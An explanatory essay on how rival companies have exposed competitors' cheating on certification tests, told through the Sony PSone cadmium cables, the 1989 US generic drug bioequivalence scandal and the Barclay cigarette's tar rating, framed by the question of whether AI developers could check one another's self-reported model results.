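# Rival companies that exposed competitors' cheating on certification tests

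## How certification tests are cheated and why a rival may notice

A certification test is one that a product must pass, or whose results its maker must declare, before anyone may sell the product or attach an official label or rating to it. For example, a car needs an approved emissions figure, and a refrigerator with an efficiency label needs a measured electricity consumption. The certifier is the regulator or private body that accepts the result and grants the approval.

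Makers sometimes cheat on certification tests, and since the 1980s rival companies have uncovered some of the cheating because they had a reason to look and the skill to understand what they saw. The question now is whether rivals could do the same in AI, a newer industry. AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models, publish scores and safety claims for models that they have largely tested themselves. Their closest rivals have much the same expertise and motive to check.

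### The PlayStation cable

A favourite story in the electronics trade is about a rival's tip. In late 2001 Dutch officials inspected a distribution centre in Tilburg and examined cables supplied with the PSone, a later, smaller version of Sony's first PlayStation. The cables contained cadmium, a metal once used as a stabiliser and pigment in plastics that can damage the kidneys if enough builds up in the body. European rules allowed 0.01 per cent. The cables contained between three and more than 20 times that limit, according to a Dutch government statement reported by Reuters and preserved in Neowin's *Dutch Govt. Blocks Sale of Sony Playstation Ones*. The government blocked the sale of more than 1.3 million consoles and 800,000 accessories just before Christmas. Sony replaced the cables and, according to The Register's *Dutch officials seize cadmium-packed PlayStation kit* (2001), expected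 to resume limited shipments by mid-December.

Business-school researchers Plambeck and Taylor (2015) write in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* that the Dutch acted "reputedly in response to a tip from one of Sony's competitors" and that Sony missed $110 million in revenue, but nearly every part of this account needs a caveat.

They date the affair to 2002, which is too late, since The Register's article appeared on 5 December 2001. According to the government statement, the block happened in November. Hidemi Tomita of Sony's compliance office dates the inspection to October 2001 in *ソニーのグリーン調達* ("Sony's Green Procurement", 2004). These dates are reasonably consistent, so the inspection, block and headlines were probably three stages of one event.

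The cost to Sony is uncertain, and the company would not give a figure at the time. Christian and Fry recall in *RoHS War Stories*, an industry paper, that Sony once admitted on its website to a loss of $100 million. Neowin's *Sony denies Playstation I cadmium recall* reports that the Taiwanese press wrote of a possible $320 million in lost sales.

The claim that a competitor tipped off the Dutch about Sony is hearsay. *EU Vehemently Targeting Lead*, an article in the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, says Sony was "most likely ratted out by competitor" but offers no evidence. Christian and Fry only wonder whether somebody tipped off the Dutch. Neither the government statement nor Tomita's account mentions an informer, and Tomita describes the visit as a check on compliance with the cadmium directive. This is weak evidence against a tip, because an authority protecting an informer would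 have described the visit in the same way.

No one has established that Sony cheated. Tomita writes that the company had already surveyed its suppliers about cadmium and confirmed that their parts contained none. If so, something went wrong further up the supply chain without Sony's knowledge. Plambeck and Taylor report that competitor testing, in which a company buys and tests a rival's product to see whether it meets the standard, has become increasingly common since the Sony case. Christian and Fry, writing after the European Union's broader restrictions on hazardous substances in electronics (RoHS) took effect in 2006, described reporting rivals to the authorities as "becoming commonplace" and said that some member states encouraged it.

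### How a certification test works

A certification test is based on a standard, which sets a limit and usually a method of measurement. *Oversight of hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment (RoHS)*, from the Dutch inspectorate ILT, gives the RoHS limit for cadmium as 0.01 per cent by weight, or 100 parts per million. The limit applies to each separable, uniform material in the device, so a single strip of plastic with too much cadmium makes a whole console illegal.

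Next, because nobody can test every unit, one or a few are chosen to represent all the units that the factory will ever make. The manufacturer, or a laboratory that it has chosen and pays, usually measures this sample. The certifier then reads the report and accepts or rejects it, in most schemes without ever touching the product. Under RoHS, the maker declares that its product complies and attaches the CE mark (the European sign of conformity) without submitting a report for approval, and the authorities inspect some goods afterwards.

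Regulators rely on paperwork because they cannot fully test every model on the market. Plambeck and Taylor cite an estimate that checking a single personal computer would mean taking it apart and testing about 3,000 constituent materials for each of six restricted substances, at a cost of up to $200,000.

Compliance documents can be very poor, and Christian and Fry collected examples. One laboratory ground a whole part into powder before measuring it, which mixes a contaminated layer with the clean material around it and can bring an illegal concentration under the limit. Another report, from a well-known laboratory, identified one of the materials in a connector only as "Red liquid". One supplier certified that its part was compliant but added that it had done no testing and did not intend to do any. Chris Smith, who led the RoHS team at Britain's National Weights and Measures Laboratory,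 told Wilson (2007), in *Vendor admits to RoHS misconduct*, of several cases in which a company's own compliance documents showed that the product failed, but the staff who received them could not tell.

Recent figures suggest that this has not changed much. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Enforcement 5/26* (2026) reports that inspectors examined 209 home electronics products and found prohibited levels of chemicals in 63 of them (30 per cent). The inspectors picked many of the products from companies they had inspected before, some of which had failed, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole market. More importantly, 83 per cent of the products that broke the RoHS limits still carried the CE mark, according to a summary by the testing firm SGS.

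### Four ways to cheat

A maker that wants a pass it has not earned can attack any of these steps.

- It can switch the sample: a mattress company sends the fire laboratory a mattress with flame-resistant filling and sells one without it.
- It can falsify the data, or the inputs from which someone else calculates the result: a boiler company measures an efficiency of 84 per cent and reports 91.
- It can design the product to do well only under test conditions: Volkswagen, in the example that Smith (2018) gives in an article for Stanford's business school, made diesel cars whose emissions looked lower in government tests than they were on the road.
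- It can change the product after approval: a toy company passes with lead-free paint and a year later goes back to the cheaper leaded kind.

These methods leave different traces, which determine what an outsider can find. With both sample switching and changes made after approval, the product on sale differs from the one that passed, and anyone who buys one and repeats the test can discover that. To tell which of the two happened, an investigator needs a retained sample, a specimen of what the laboratory tested that someone kept for later examination. An outsider can also detect falsified data by repeating the measurement, provided the falsification is larger than the ordinary variation between units and between laboratories.

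Cheating is harder to detect when a company designs the product for the test. An outsider who repeats the official procedure exactly will get the official result, because the product does pass. The cheating shows up only when somebody tests under other conditions, and few people pay for that unless they already suspect something.

A failed retest is also weak evidence of intent. Smith of the British laboratory told Wilson that most of the electronics his agency tested broke the substance limits, though "the degrees of failure are small or questionable". He traced the recurring lead problem to factories that ran leaded and lead-free production lines side by side. Christian and Fry describe a deliberate case, in which an auditor doubted a lock mechanism that came with a compliance certificate, tested it with a drop of reagent and found a banned form of chromium. The supplier admitted by telephone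 that it had known. In another inspection, somebody noticed a shiny patch of solder on a circuit board, where lead-free solder dries dull. The manufacturer explained that it had reworked the board with leaded solder and had assumed nobody would mind, given the effort it had put into the original conversion. It is hard to say whether this was cheating or sloppiness, and a company that had only bought the product could not have found out.

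### What a rival can see

Plambeck and Taylor give several reasons why a competitor can find a violation more cheaply than a regulator. It knows where to look, and it already has the equipment and staff because it must test its own products. It often buys competing products anyway to see how good they are, so running one more test on them costs little.

That last advantage is probably the largest. For the personal computer, with its 3,000 materials and six substances, a regulator that starts from nothing faces some 18,000 possible violations. A rival that has struggled with the same problem in its own factory, and knows which cable suppliers have a bad reputation, may need to check only a few of them. Once it finds the fault, it can tell the regulator which component to cut out and what to measure. The regulator can then confirm the fault with far less work than it takes to find one, so it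 makes sense for the party with the best idea of where to look to do the searching.

A rival's engineers also know what the technology can achieve. A certifier has little reason to question an excellent result, but an engineer who has spent three years failing to match it, with the same materials and similar suppliers, will want to know how the other company did it. The engineer can become suspicious from the published figure alone, without buying or testing the product. That suspicion is weak evidence, since the other company may simply have better engineers, but it helps the rival decide which product to buy and test.

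Rivals also have a financial incentive to expose cheating that civil servants lack. A company that cheats saves the cost of compliance and can charge less, or it advertises a rating that honest companies cannot match. Either way, honest companies lose sales to it, and they gain if it leaves the market. Plambeck told Smith that a firm deciding how much to spend on testing others will consider the higher price it can charge once it has eliminated a competitor. Her study with Taylor builds an economic model on that incentive.

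### Why its word is suspect

A company that accuses a competitor of cheating sells more if people believe the accusation, whether or not it is true. This gives the company a reason to look for cheating, but it is also a reason to doubt what the company reports.

Plambeck and Taylor give two reasons why regulators are not overwhelmed by false reports. Regulators act only on what they can confirm, so a vague or invented report achieves nothing. Lying to the authorities is also a crime in many countries, and in the United States it can bring fines and up to five years in prison. Both reasons are good when the evidence is a piece of plastic that a second laboratory can measure. They are weaker when confirmation is slow or the standard is open to interpretation, and weaker still when the rival goes to the newspapers instead of the regulator, because an accusation can harm the competitor before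 anyone has checked it.

An accuser can also be sincere but wrong. The portable X-ray instruments that companies use to screen for restricted metals can give too high a reading for cadmium if the material contains tin or antimony, because the signals overlap. Testers can also misjudge lead, which is legal in some uses and illegal in others. Christian and Fry describe testers who failed a stacked chip for its leaded solder balls and were embarrassed when the supplier pointed out that the rules allow them in the type of chip used for the upper part. Those testers had no stake in the result, but a competitor would have had a reason to stop checking once it got the result it wanted.

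A company may dispute even an official finding. Sony had reservations about the Dutch authorities' reading of the law, according to Plasteurope.com's *Delivery of Sony's "PSone" suspended due to high cadmium levels* (2002), and it denied that there was excess cadmium after running its own tests, according to the second Neowin report. If the measurements had come from Nintendo or Microsoft, few people would have known whom to believe.

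A rival can also introduce a subtler bias by choosing which products to test and which results to pass on. Even if every report it files is accurate, the authorities will get a distorted picture of the market that includes the strongest competitor's faults but omits the accuser's own. Anonymity makes this worse because the public cannot see who complained. It also makes stories like the PlayStation tip hard to confirm, since a company that informs on a competitor in private may not want the credit.

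### Three kinds of rival

A direct competitor, which sells a similar product to the same buyers, has the clearest motive to expose cheating but the least access to evidence. It can buy the product and read the published figures, but it cannot see the maker's test records or enter the factory. Some authorities now expect competitors to report violations anyway. In the Netherlands, a company that makes, imports or distributes electronics must immediately notify ILT of any device that breaks the RoHS rules, including another company's, and must attach photographs and documents.

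Some companies buy components, or whole products to sell under their own names, from a firm they compete with elsewhere. Such a customer can learn far more than a rival that buys the product in a shop, because it receives the compliance papers and can insist on an explanation. If its own name is on the product, it has a strong reason to want one. Christian and Fry's paper describes one customer's investigation, though it doesn't identify the companies as rivals. A test of a Bluetooth headset found illegal lead on one tiny component. The supplier took some convincing, but an audit at its premises found deficiencies in its processes, which it corrected. A customer also has reasons to stay silent. Plambeck told Smith that a company may decline to report a violation if the publicity would harm its own business, or if a supplier that both companies use is to blame. Exposing a supplier may also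 quickly leave the customer with nothing to sell.

A trade association of competitors can spread the cost of testing over its members and complain in its own name, so that no company has to face the accused alone. EHS Daily Advisor lists industry associations, along with competitors and consumer groups, among those who report non-compliant firms. An association has good reason to pursue an outsider that undercuts its members, or a member that cheats when the others don't, but very little reason to report a practice that most of its members share.

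## Mylan's private detectives and the US generic drug scandal, 1987 to 1993

Mylan's complaint of official favoritism started the investigation that uncovered faked tests in the American generic drug scandal of 1989. The generic drug maker suspected that a government official was delaying its applications and rushing its competitors' through. Its detectives found evidence that drug companies were giving him gifts. Congress, prosecutors and federal inspectors then investigated the companies and learned that some had sent laboratories another manufacturer's medicine in place of their own.

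### How a company proves that its copy works

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug that other companies may sell once the patent has expired. It has the same active ingredient, but its fillers and binders can differ, which affects how quickly a capsule releases the drug and how much of it the body absorbs. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company seeking approval for a generic from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to repeat the brand-name company's clinical trials. It must show that its copy is bioequivalent, meaning that the active ingredient reaches the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount.

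To test this, a laboratory gives volunteers the copy and the brand-name drug on separate occasions, takes blood at intervals and compares the readings. The FDA usually allowed a difference of 20 per cent either way, according to Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter on drug regulation. The generic company often hired an outside laboratory for the study and supplied the capsules itself. If the company filled those capsules with the brand-name drug, the laboratory would compare that drug with itself and get an excellent result that was unrelated to the copy.

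Companies also had a strong reason to hurry. In an oral history for the FDA (2001), James Ritz, an investigator who spent the 1990s on the resulting prosecutions, explained that the first generic version approved takes most of the generic sales and largely keeps them. A company whose copy did not work therefore stood to lose a great deal by spending another year in the laboratory. Honest companies watched one another's approval dates closely for the same reason.

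### What Mylan's detectives found

On 11 May 1989, Mylan's executives told a House of Representatives subcommittee chaired by John Dingell of Michigan that the FDA had deliberately delayed five of their applications, as Pink Sheet's *MYLAN DIAZEPAM APPROVAL WAS DELAYED BY FDA* reports. Mylan had submitted one of them, for the blood-pressure drug clonidine, in November 1984. According to Mylan's chairman, Roy McKnight, when the application was nearly ready for approval, the FDA gave it to a second reviewer, who started again. She recommended approval, but her superior, Charles Chang, set it aside for two months and then gave it to a third reviewer, who also started again. The FDA approved the drug in June 1987. Another reviewer needed only nine months for a Mylan product that combined clonidine with a second drug.

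A slow approval is weak evidence of corruption, because the application may have been bad. Barre National, another company that testified, complained of irregular reviews but said it could not show discrimination. Mylan had more specific information. On 17 March 1987 a former FDA chemist told the company that other firms were paying for quick reviews and that officials were deliberately obstructing Mylan. A few weeks later, McKnight testified, Mylan confirmed a rumour that Chang had told his staff to "lose jackets" (the application files) and invent excuses for delay. McKnight said that Marvin Seife, who ran the generic drugs division, refused to intervene.

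Mylan then hired private detectives to investigate Chang. In a recollection published by Lachman Consultants, a former FDA official says that one of them would take Chang's rubbish after he had put it out for the night, search it and return it before the collectors came. The official calls this the "Garbage Can Caper". Pink Sheet's *GENERIC DRUG PROBE INCLUDES "TWO MORE" FDAers BEING INVESTIGATED BY U.S. ATTORNEY* reports that a detective found torn pages from an application by American Therapeutics, one of Mylan's competitors, outside Chang's home in Potomac, Maryland. Dingell said that the detectives had also obtained photographs and documents which strongly suggested that Chang was receiving valuable gifts from generic companies. The detectives did not need access to a competitor's laboratory for any of this, and none of their evidence concerned a test.

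Mylan took its evidence to Dingell's subcommittee in June 1988. According to Ritz, who learned part of the story later from others, a representative of Mylan's owner had gone to the FDA first and turned to Congress when nothing happened. In the Lachman Consultants recollection, by contrast, the detective's evidence went to the FDA and started the inquiry there. In both accounts, the agency did not act on the first complaints.

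The FDA already had warnings before Mylan complained. In December 1985 an anonymous caller told Seife that Chang was involved with an executive at American Therapeutics. Seife informed the agency's ethics division and heard nothing more, so he began steering that company's applications away from Chang, and later several other companies' applications too. He testified that he had not tried to find out which competitors the favouritism might be hurting. Ritz remembered similar suspicions about the same division from around 1980, which he said the agency had "glossed over". Mylan added physical evidence, which it paid to collect and took to people outside the agency.

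Chang resigned in April 1989 and pleaded guilty the next month to two counts of racketeering for accepting a free trip to Hong Kong and some furniture. By July prosecutors had charged two more reviewers, one of whom had pleaded guilty. By Dingell's count, companies had paid or tried to pay seven of the division's 30 chemists and information officers.

### The fear of retaliation

For almost a year, until the hearing of 11 May 1989, the public did not know that Mylan had started the investigation, though people in the trade had guessed. McKnight testified that an FDA employee, Walter Kletch, had told Mylan it would never get approvals for its factory in Puerto Rico. Two months later prosecutors charged Kletch with accepting $1,000 in gift certificates from the head of a competing company.

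On the afternoon of the hearing, an FDA inspector arrived at the main factory of Barr Laboratories, which also testified that day. Dingell demanded a list of everyone at the agency who had known about the visit in advance. Pink Sheet's *SUPERPHARM BIO SAMPLE SWITCH ALLEGED* reports that the FDA broke off the inspection after he complained that the timing looked like revenge. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the agency was inspecting much of the industry that spring. But a drug company needs the FDA's permission for every new product, and an official can punish it by working slowly, which is very hard to prove. Mylan was in a worse position than a console maker informing on Sony, because the people it accused worked for its own certifier.

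Some of Mylan's complaints later looked weaker. It had told the subcommittee that the FDA held back its version of the sedative clorazepate to help a new company, Able Labs, whose factory had not met manufacturing standards. When inspectors examined a dozen generic firms that year, Able was one of two with basically clean reports. This does not disprove the alleged favouritism, and the factory may still have fallen short of the standards two years earlier.

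### Vitarine

The FDA began its special inspections of 12 generic firms in April and May 1989. Inspectors took copies of at least three of a company's applications to each factory and compared them with the production records. Routine inspections had not uncovered the fraud, but this simple comparison was very productive.

At Vitarine Pharmaceuticals in New York, inspector Laurence Daurio learned that the company had overstated its batch sizes and that records were missing. Vitarine recalled 12 drugs in mid-May. Its executives then told Daurio that they were stopping distribution of 25 products because Steven Colton, the former head of research and development, had not made the batches as the records described. A notebook kept by one of Colton's subordinates confirmed the falsification.

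Vitarine later told Daurio that it had substituted the original drug for its own copy in five bioequivalence studies. Only one of the five products had reached the market, a copy of SmithKline's blood-pressure drug Dyazide. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug* reports that Vitarine's chief executive, Roger Jordan, confirmed the Dyazide switch to Reuters and said it had happened without his knowledge. An abstract of a Wall Street Journal article, held by the journalists' association IRE (1989), describes an employee cracking open the other company's capsules to have the contents tested as Vitarine's own.

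Jordan presented the disclosure as voluntary, but according to the abstract, the FDA discovered the fraud. In Daurio's testimony, which is consistent with both accounts, inspectors found false records and the company then reported the switches. None of these sources explains what prompted the final admission, but Vitarine had little to gain by waiting once inspectors were reading the research notebooks. No competitor appears at this stage.

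Pink Sheet's *BOLAR, VITARINE AND EXECS RAISFELD AND JORDAN INDICTED* reports that a court later sentenced Colton to 27 months in prison for making false statements and for substituting six original drugs, one more than the company had first reported.

### Bolar and the switched retained samples

Vitarine's admission led directly to the discovery of the Bolar case. PharmaKinetics, a contract laboratory in Baltimore, had tested both Vitarine's product and a version of Dyazide from Bolar, which Ritz called the flagship of the generic industry. Pink Sheet's *PHARMAKINETICS FORMER CHIEF SCIENTIST PERKAL PLEADS GUILTY* summarises court papers that give the sequence of events almost day by day.

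On 23 June 1989 Mark Perkal, chief scientist at PharmaKinetics, heard about Vitarine and decided to check the capsules that Bolar had supplied in late 1986. The laboratory had kept samples, and Perkal saw that their contents were closer in colour to SmithKline's product than to the one Bolar sold. Three days later the laboratory's chief executive telephoned Bolar, and on 27 June two Bolar officials came to Baltimore. They admitted to Perkal that Bolar had substituted the brand-name drug for its own, and asked him to let them replace the capsules before the FDA collected them.

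Perkal refused several times. The Bolar officials threatened to withdraw their business, leave past bills unpaid and bring the laboratory down with them if Bolar fell. Perkal said he would consider it only after consulting his rabbi, so all three flew to New York. The rabbi concluded that Bolar would not give up, and advised Perkal to keep his part as small as possible if he let the switch go ahead. On 28 June one of the officials switched the capsules, and on 30 June FDA investigators collected Bolar's genuine product. Perkal then wrote a false memorandum about his contacts with Bolar, and it reached the FDA, the subcommittee and a grand jury.

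The laboratory's own records exposed the substitution. On 1 August the subcommittee told the FDA about PharmaKinetics memoranda from June that described the test capsules' contents as "darker yellow" than other Bolar samples. Bolar still denied any switch, according to Pink Sheet's *SMITHKLINE ATTACKS GENERIC SUBSTITUTION FOR DYAZIDE*. Pink Sheet reported later that year that Bolar had commissioned another bioequivalence study in San Francisco, hoping to submit the results before the FDA revoked its approval. In March 1991 Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 counts of fraud and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. Perkal and PharmaKinetics pleaded guilty to obstructing justice that June, and the laboratory agreed to pay $200,000. Prosecutors found no evidence that Perkal had taken a bribe.

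PharmaKinetics had suspected Bolar before. In 1982 its staff examined four batches of tablets that Bolar had submitted as its copy of the psychiatric drug Mellaril. They believed the tablets were Mellaril itself and refused to test them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. They wrote to Bolar, which sent tablets that looked legitimate, and the study went ahead. The FDA came across the letter only in 1989. The laboratory was probably right about the original tablets, but Bolar was its customer, so it resolved the problem privately and kept working for the company.

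For over a year, Bolar and Vitarine were the only companies with approved generic versions of Dyazide, so each was well placed to question how the other had won approval. In December 1992 a grand jury indicted both on charges of fixing prices and sharing out customers between February 1988 and April 1989. They were also accused of making an "exclusivity" agreement with a testing laboratory in Maryland to keep competitors out. Bolar's former president, Robert Shulman, pleaded guilty to his part in the price-fixing. Nothing in the charges suggests that either company knew of the other's switch, but companies that are dividing a market between them have little reason to investigate each other's products.

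### Par's tablets

Par Pharmaceutical, which had paid FDA reviewers, also deceived inspectors about a sample, though possibly for a different reason. Par sold a copy of Maxzide, which Mylan had developed and sold with a partner, Lederle, and which had the same two active ingredients as Dyazide. On 6 July 1989 an FDA inspector asked for leftover tablets from Par's bioequivalence study. R. K. Patel, a Par founder, gave him tablets from a current production batch instead, and another Par official saw the exchange. According to Dingell, an executive vice-president learned of it that day, but Par did not tell the FDA until 21 July. Par recalled the drug three days later, as Citeline's *PAR's GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH* reports.

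Dingell thought Par had probably disguised Maxzide as its own product in the study, as Vitarine had done with Dyazide. The FDA suggested instead that the tested tablets lacked an ingredient, sodium bicarbonate, and that Patel was hiding the omission. Under either explanation, the tested tablets differed from those on sale, but only Dingell's would mean that Par had tested the original drug against itself. The inspector also found a school composition book marked "off-the-record", in which Par's staff had noted unauthorised reworking of products and an invented batch record.

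Jordan's statement and the inspector's testimony both make clear that Vitarine used Dyazide. Some later accounts name Maxzide instead, a mistake that probably comes from confusing Vitarine with Par, which made its own admission about a month later over a drug with the same ingredients.

### Why SmithKline was not first

SmithKline had the most to gain from exposing the Dyazide copies. Its American sales of the drug fell from $320 million in 1987 to $153 million in 1988, when the generic versions took hold, and rose to $186 million in 1989 as the scandal broke, according to Pink Sheet's *SMITHKLINE BEECHAM SEEKING MONETARY DAMAGES FROM BOLAR, SCHEIN, VITARINE*. SmithKline knew the drug better than anyone, but it did not write to pharmacists and doctors about the fraud until 3 August 1989, after Vitarine had confessed and the subcommittee had released the papers on Bolar. It later sued both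 companies.

There is no sign that SmithKline suspected a switch before then. It could buy Bolar's capsules in any pharmacy and open them, but a paler powder would not have been evidence of a switch, since a generic copy may legally contain different fillers. Comparing the capsules Bolar sold with those it had sent for testing could have revealed the switch, but the tested capsules were on a shelf in Baltimore.

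SmithKline could have run its own bioequivalence study on capsules it had bought, but recruiting volunteers and measuring drug levels in their blood is far more work than screening a cable for cadmium. A bad result would have shown that Bolar's copy differed from Dyazide but not why, and Bolar could have responded by citing an official study in which the two had matched.

SmithKline may also have had a reason to avoid comparisons with its drug, Dyazide. Dingell later said that, by the FDA's usual 20 per cent limits, Dyazide "may not be bioequivalent to itself from lot to lot". The FDA required extra tests before approving the first legitimate equivalent, made by Geneva Pharmaceuticals, in 1991, partly because the body absorbed SmithKline's formulation poorly, according to Pink Sheet's *GENEVA PHARMACEUTICALS HAS FIRST LEGITIMATE AB-RATED GENERIC DYAZIDE*. An inconsistent original drug is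 hard to copy, which may explain why two companies cheated on this one, and it would have been an awkward standard for SmithKline to defend in public. Any effect on SmithKline's decisions is a guess, and its lack of access to the tested capsules is enough to explain its silence.

### Mylan's $200 million suit

On 8 June 1989, two weeks before Perkal checked the retained samples, Mylan sued seven companies, several of their officers and consultants, and five former FDA employees for $200 million in damages. Its antitrust and racketeering claims concerned the corruption of the approval process. Mylan also sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising. It argued that the defendants had promoted their drugs as bioequivalent when they had obtained the approvals by fraud.

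Judge Frederic Smalkin of the federal court in Baltimore dismissed the suit on 8 December 1992. Pink Sheet's *MYLAN ANTITRUST/RICO COMPLAINT AGAINST GENERIC COMPETITORS, FDAers DISMISSED* quotes his reasoning that a company suing for false advertising must show that a statement is false or misleading, "not merely that the statement is unsubstantiated". Mylan had said that nobody had properly shown the drugs to be bioequivalent, but it had never alleged that they were not. The judge called this omission fatal, although Mylan argued that it could not make the allegation because the defendants' records were fraudulent.

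The distinction is real, because a drug can work well even though its maker cheated on the test. An FDA spokesman said of Bolar's copy of Mellaril, which had passed on the second attempt, that "the stuff that's being marketed is the real thing". The result still looks perverse, since the companies that had falsified their data benefited from the lack of reliable data. Mylan could have bought the defendants' drugs and tested them in volunteers, as the court's standard in effect required, but it would have had to pay to test many products before it knew whether it had a case.

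In *Mylan v. Matkari* (1993), named after a former executive who had admitted paying Chang $2,000, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit revived Mylan's racketeering and state-law claims. The court accepted that Mylan had described several separate schemes, even if it had not shown one conspiracy that included every defendant, according to CaseMine's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Multi-Pattern RICO Claims in Pharmaceutical Conspiracy Case*. It still rejected the false advertising claim, because Mylan had not identified any particular false or misleading statement in the defendants' advertising, and a drug's fraudulent approval was not enough by itself. In March 1994 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision (*American Home Products Corp. et al. v. Mylan Laboratories, Inc., et al*, 1994), so Mylan could pursue its competitors over the bribes.

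Later courts have not read the decision as a ban on all such suits. Tushnet (2015), in *post-POM claim based on false implication of FDA approval survives*, describes a case in Illinois in which a company accused a competitor of passing off an unapproved drug as an approved one. The judge took *Mylan* to mean only that putting a drug on the market is not in itself a false statement, and let the central claim proceed. Anyone can look up whether the FDA has approved a drug, so that plaintiff had an easier task than Mylan, whose competitors did have approvals.

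### The reforms

The investigation that began with Mylan's complaint lasted for years. Ritz estimated that by the time he retired at the end of 1999, the government had prosecuted around 35 companies and brought around 140 cases against individuals, including some people it prosecuted twice. The Lachman Consultants account gives 22 companies, 70 individuals and more than $50 million in fines. Ritz's figures include later cases against brand-name manufacturers, which may explain much of the difference.

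Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, which allows the FDA to bar people convicted of crimes connected with drug regulation from working for drug companies, and to bar convicted companies from submitting applications. Dingell had pressed for such a power in July 1989. Fines had been small compared with sales. Bolar took in more than $65 million from its version of Dyazide in the 15 months covered by the price-fixing indictment, and paid $10 million for 20 counts of fraud. For a company that depends on new approvals, losing the right to apply for them is a much greater threat than a fine. The FDA also adopted a policy that let it suspend review of a company's applications after finding a pattern of fraud in them.

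The other reform was an interim rule of 8 November 1990 that required whoever carried out a bioequivalence study to keep samples of the drugs used and hand them over on request. FDA's *Guidance for Industry* explicitly links the rule to the scandal. According to the FDA, it covers manufacturers that run their own tests and the laboratories they hire, including those abroad. An inspector can now compare the drug a company sold with the one used in its tests, a comparison SmithKline could not make.

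The rule gives the FDA, but not competitors, access to the samples, and it relies on whoever holds them to preserve them. PharmaKinetics had kept Bolar's capsules for more than two years without such a rule, then let Bolar exchange them within a week of noticing the problem. The final 1993 rule required laboratories to keep five times the quantity needed for routine tests on a batch. Companies complained of the expense, and the FDA has since stopped enforcing that amount, according to RAPS's *FDA reduces number of samples to retain for BA/BE testing*, though laboratories must still keep a smaller reserve.

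## Tobacco companies and the Barclay cigarette's tar rating, 1981 to 1985

Bolar and Vitarine could switch samples because they supplied the capsules for their own tests. But for the American test of tar in cigarettes, an independent firm bought the cigarettes in shops, so a maker that wanted a rating it had not earned had to design a cigarette that did well on the testing machine. In 1981 R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris, the two largest American cigarette companies, accused Brown & Williamson of selling such a cigarette.

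Barclay went on sale across the United States in January 1981 after a trial the previous autumn. Its maker advertised 1 milligram of tar, among the lowest figures for any brand. *An extremely compensatible cigarette by design* (Kozlowski, Dreschel and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of the launch at $150 million, the highest in the industry's history. Barclay took more than 1 per cent of the American market within six months.

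### The smoking machine

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, adopted its tar test in 1967. Before that, companies advertised figures from whatever test methods they chose, so smokers could not compare them. Harold Pillsbury, who worked in the Commission's laboratory from the start, describes the procedure in *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar*, a paper for a National Cancer Institute conference in December 1994.

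The buyers collected two packs of each variety in each of 50 places, and the laboratory chose cigarettes from them at random. Each cigarette went into one of the machine's 20 openings. The machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a butt of about 23 millimetres, at which point it burned through a string and tripped a switch. A pad caught the particles in the smoke. After five cigarettes, a technician weighed the holder and pad, subtracted their earlier weight and divided by five. Subtracting the water and nicotine left the tar. The official figure was based on 100 cigarettes and rounded to the nearest milligram.

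Dr Ogg, the Department of Agriculture chemist who devised these settings, had timed people with a stopwatch on trains and in meetings. He found that everybody smoked differently, so he picked values that seemed reasonable. He based the butt length on butts left in hotel and restaurant ashtrays. Because the settings did not represent a typical smoker, the Commission offered its figures only for comparing cigarettes. A person would get half as much tar from a 10 mg cigarette as from a 20 mg one, provided he smoked both in the same way.

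In 1970 the Commission proposed to make companies print the figures in their advertisements. The leading companies agreed to do so voluntarily, and a low number soon became a selling point.

### Grooves in the filter

Low-tar cigarettes get much of their low rating by diluting the smoke with air. A conventional one has a ring of tiny holes in the paper around the filter. When the smoker puffs, air enters through the holes and mixes with the smoke inside the filter.

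Barclay used an airtight wrapping to keep the air and smoke apart. Four grooves ran along the outside of the filter, under the outer paper, and opened at the mouth end. Air entered the grooves through holes in the paper and travelled straight to the mouth, while the smoke came through the middle of the filter.

The machine's holder gripped the cigarette very gently, so the grooves stayed open and the machine drew smoke heavily diluted with air. A smoker's lips could block the grooves by pressing the paper into them or covering their openings, and the wrapping left the air no other way through. The smoker still took a full puff, but drew more of it through the burning tobacco.

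A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a cigarette would give 5 mg of tar with no ventilation, and air makes up 80 per cent of each puff on the machine.

| State of the grooves | Air in a 35 ml puff | Smoke in the puff | Tar per cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 28 ml (80%) | 7 ml | 1 mg |
| Ventilation down by a third | 18.7 ml (53%) | 16.3 ml | 2.3 mg |
| Ventilation down by half | 14 ml (40%) | 21 ml | 3 mg |
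| Closed | 0 ml | 35 ml | 5 mg |

If air makes up 80 per cent of a puff, losing half the ventilation triples the tar. If air makes up 20 per cent, the same loss adds only an eighth, so blocking the ventilation causes the largest proportional increase in cigarettes with very low tar ratings. This calculation assumes that tar rises in proportion to the smoke drawn through the tobacco. The real increase is probably larger, because ventilation also slows the smoke and helps the filter catch more of it, as Townsend explains in *Cigarette Design Technologies Reduce Smoke Yield and Expand Consumer Choices*, another paper from the 1994 conference.

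### What the rivals did first

Cigarette companies routinely take apart each other's new products. Barclay went on trial sale in September 1980, and on 9 September Lorillard noted in a memo that it seemed to produce two or three times as much smoke as Carlton, another cigarette rated at 1 mg of tar. The next day Reynolds recorded that Barclay delivered far more particulate matter when a holder squeezed the filter harder. Philip Morris and American Tobacco had worked out much the same explanation by mid-October. The main clue was the strong taste, which any smoker could notice but only a cigarette engineer would know was suspicious at 1 mg of tar.

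The rivals took other steps before going to the regulator. Philip Morris's general counsel telephoned Brown & Williamson about Barclay in September, and within weeks Philip Morris had begun "Project Grow" to develop its own version of the filter. Reynolds and American Tobacco also considered copying it. Kozlowski and colleagues searched the companies' internal documents and found no evidence that any of these copies reached the market.

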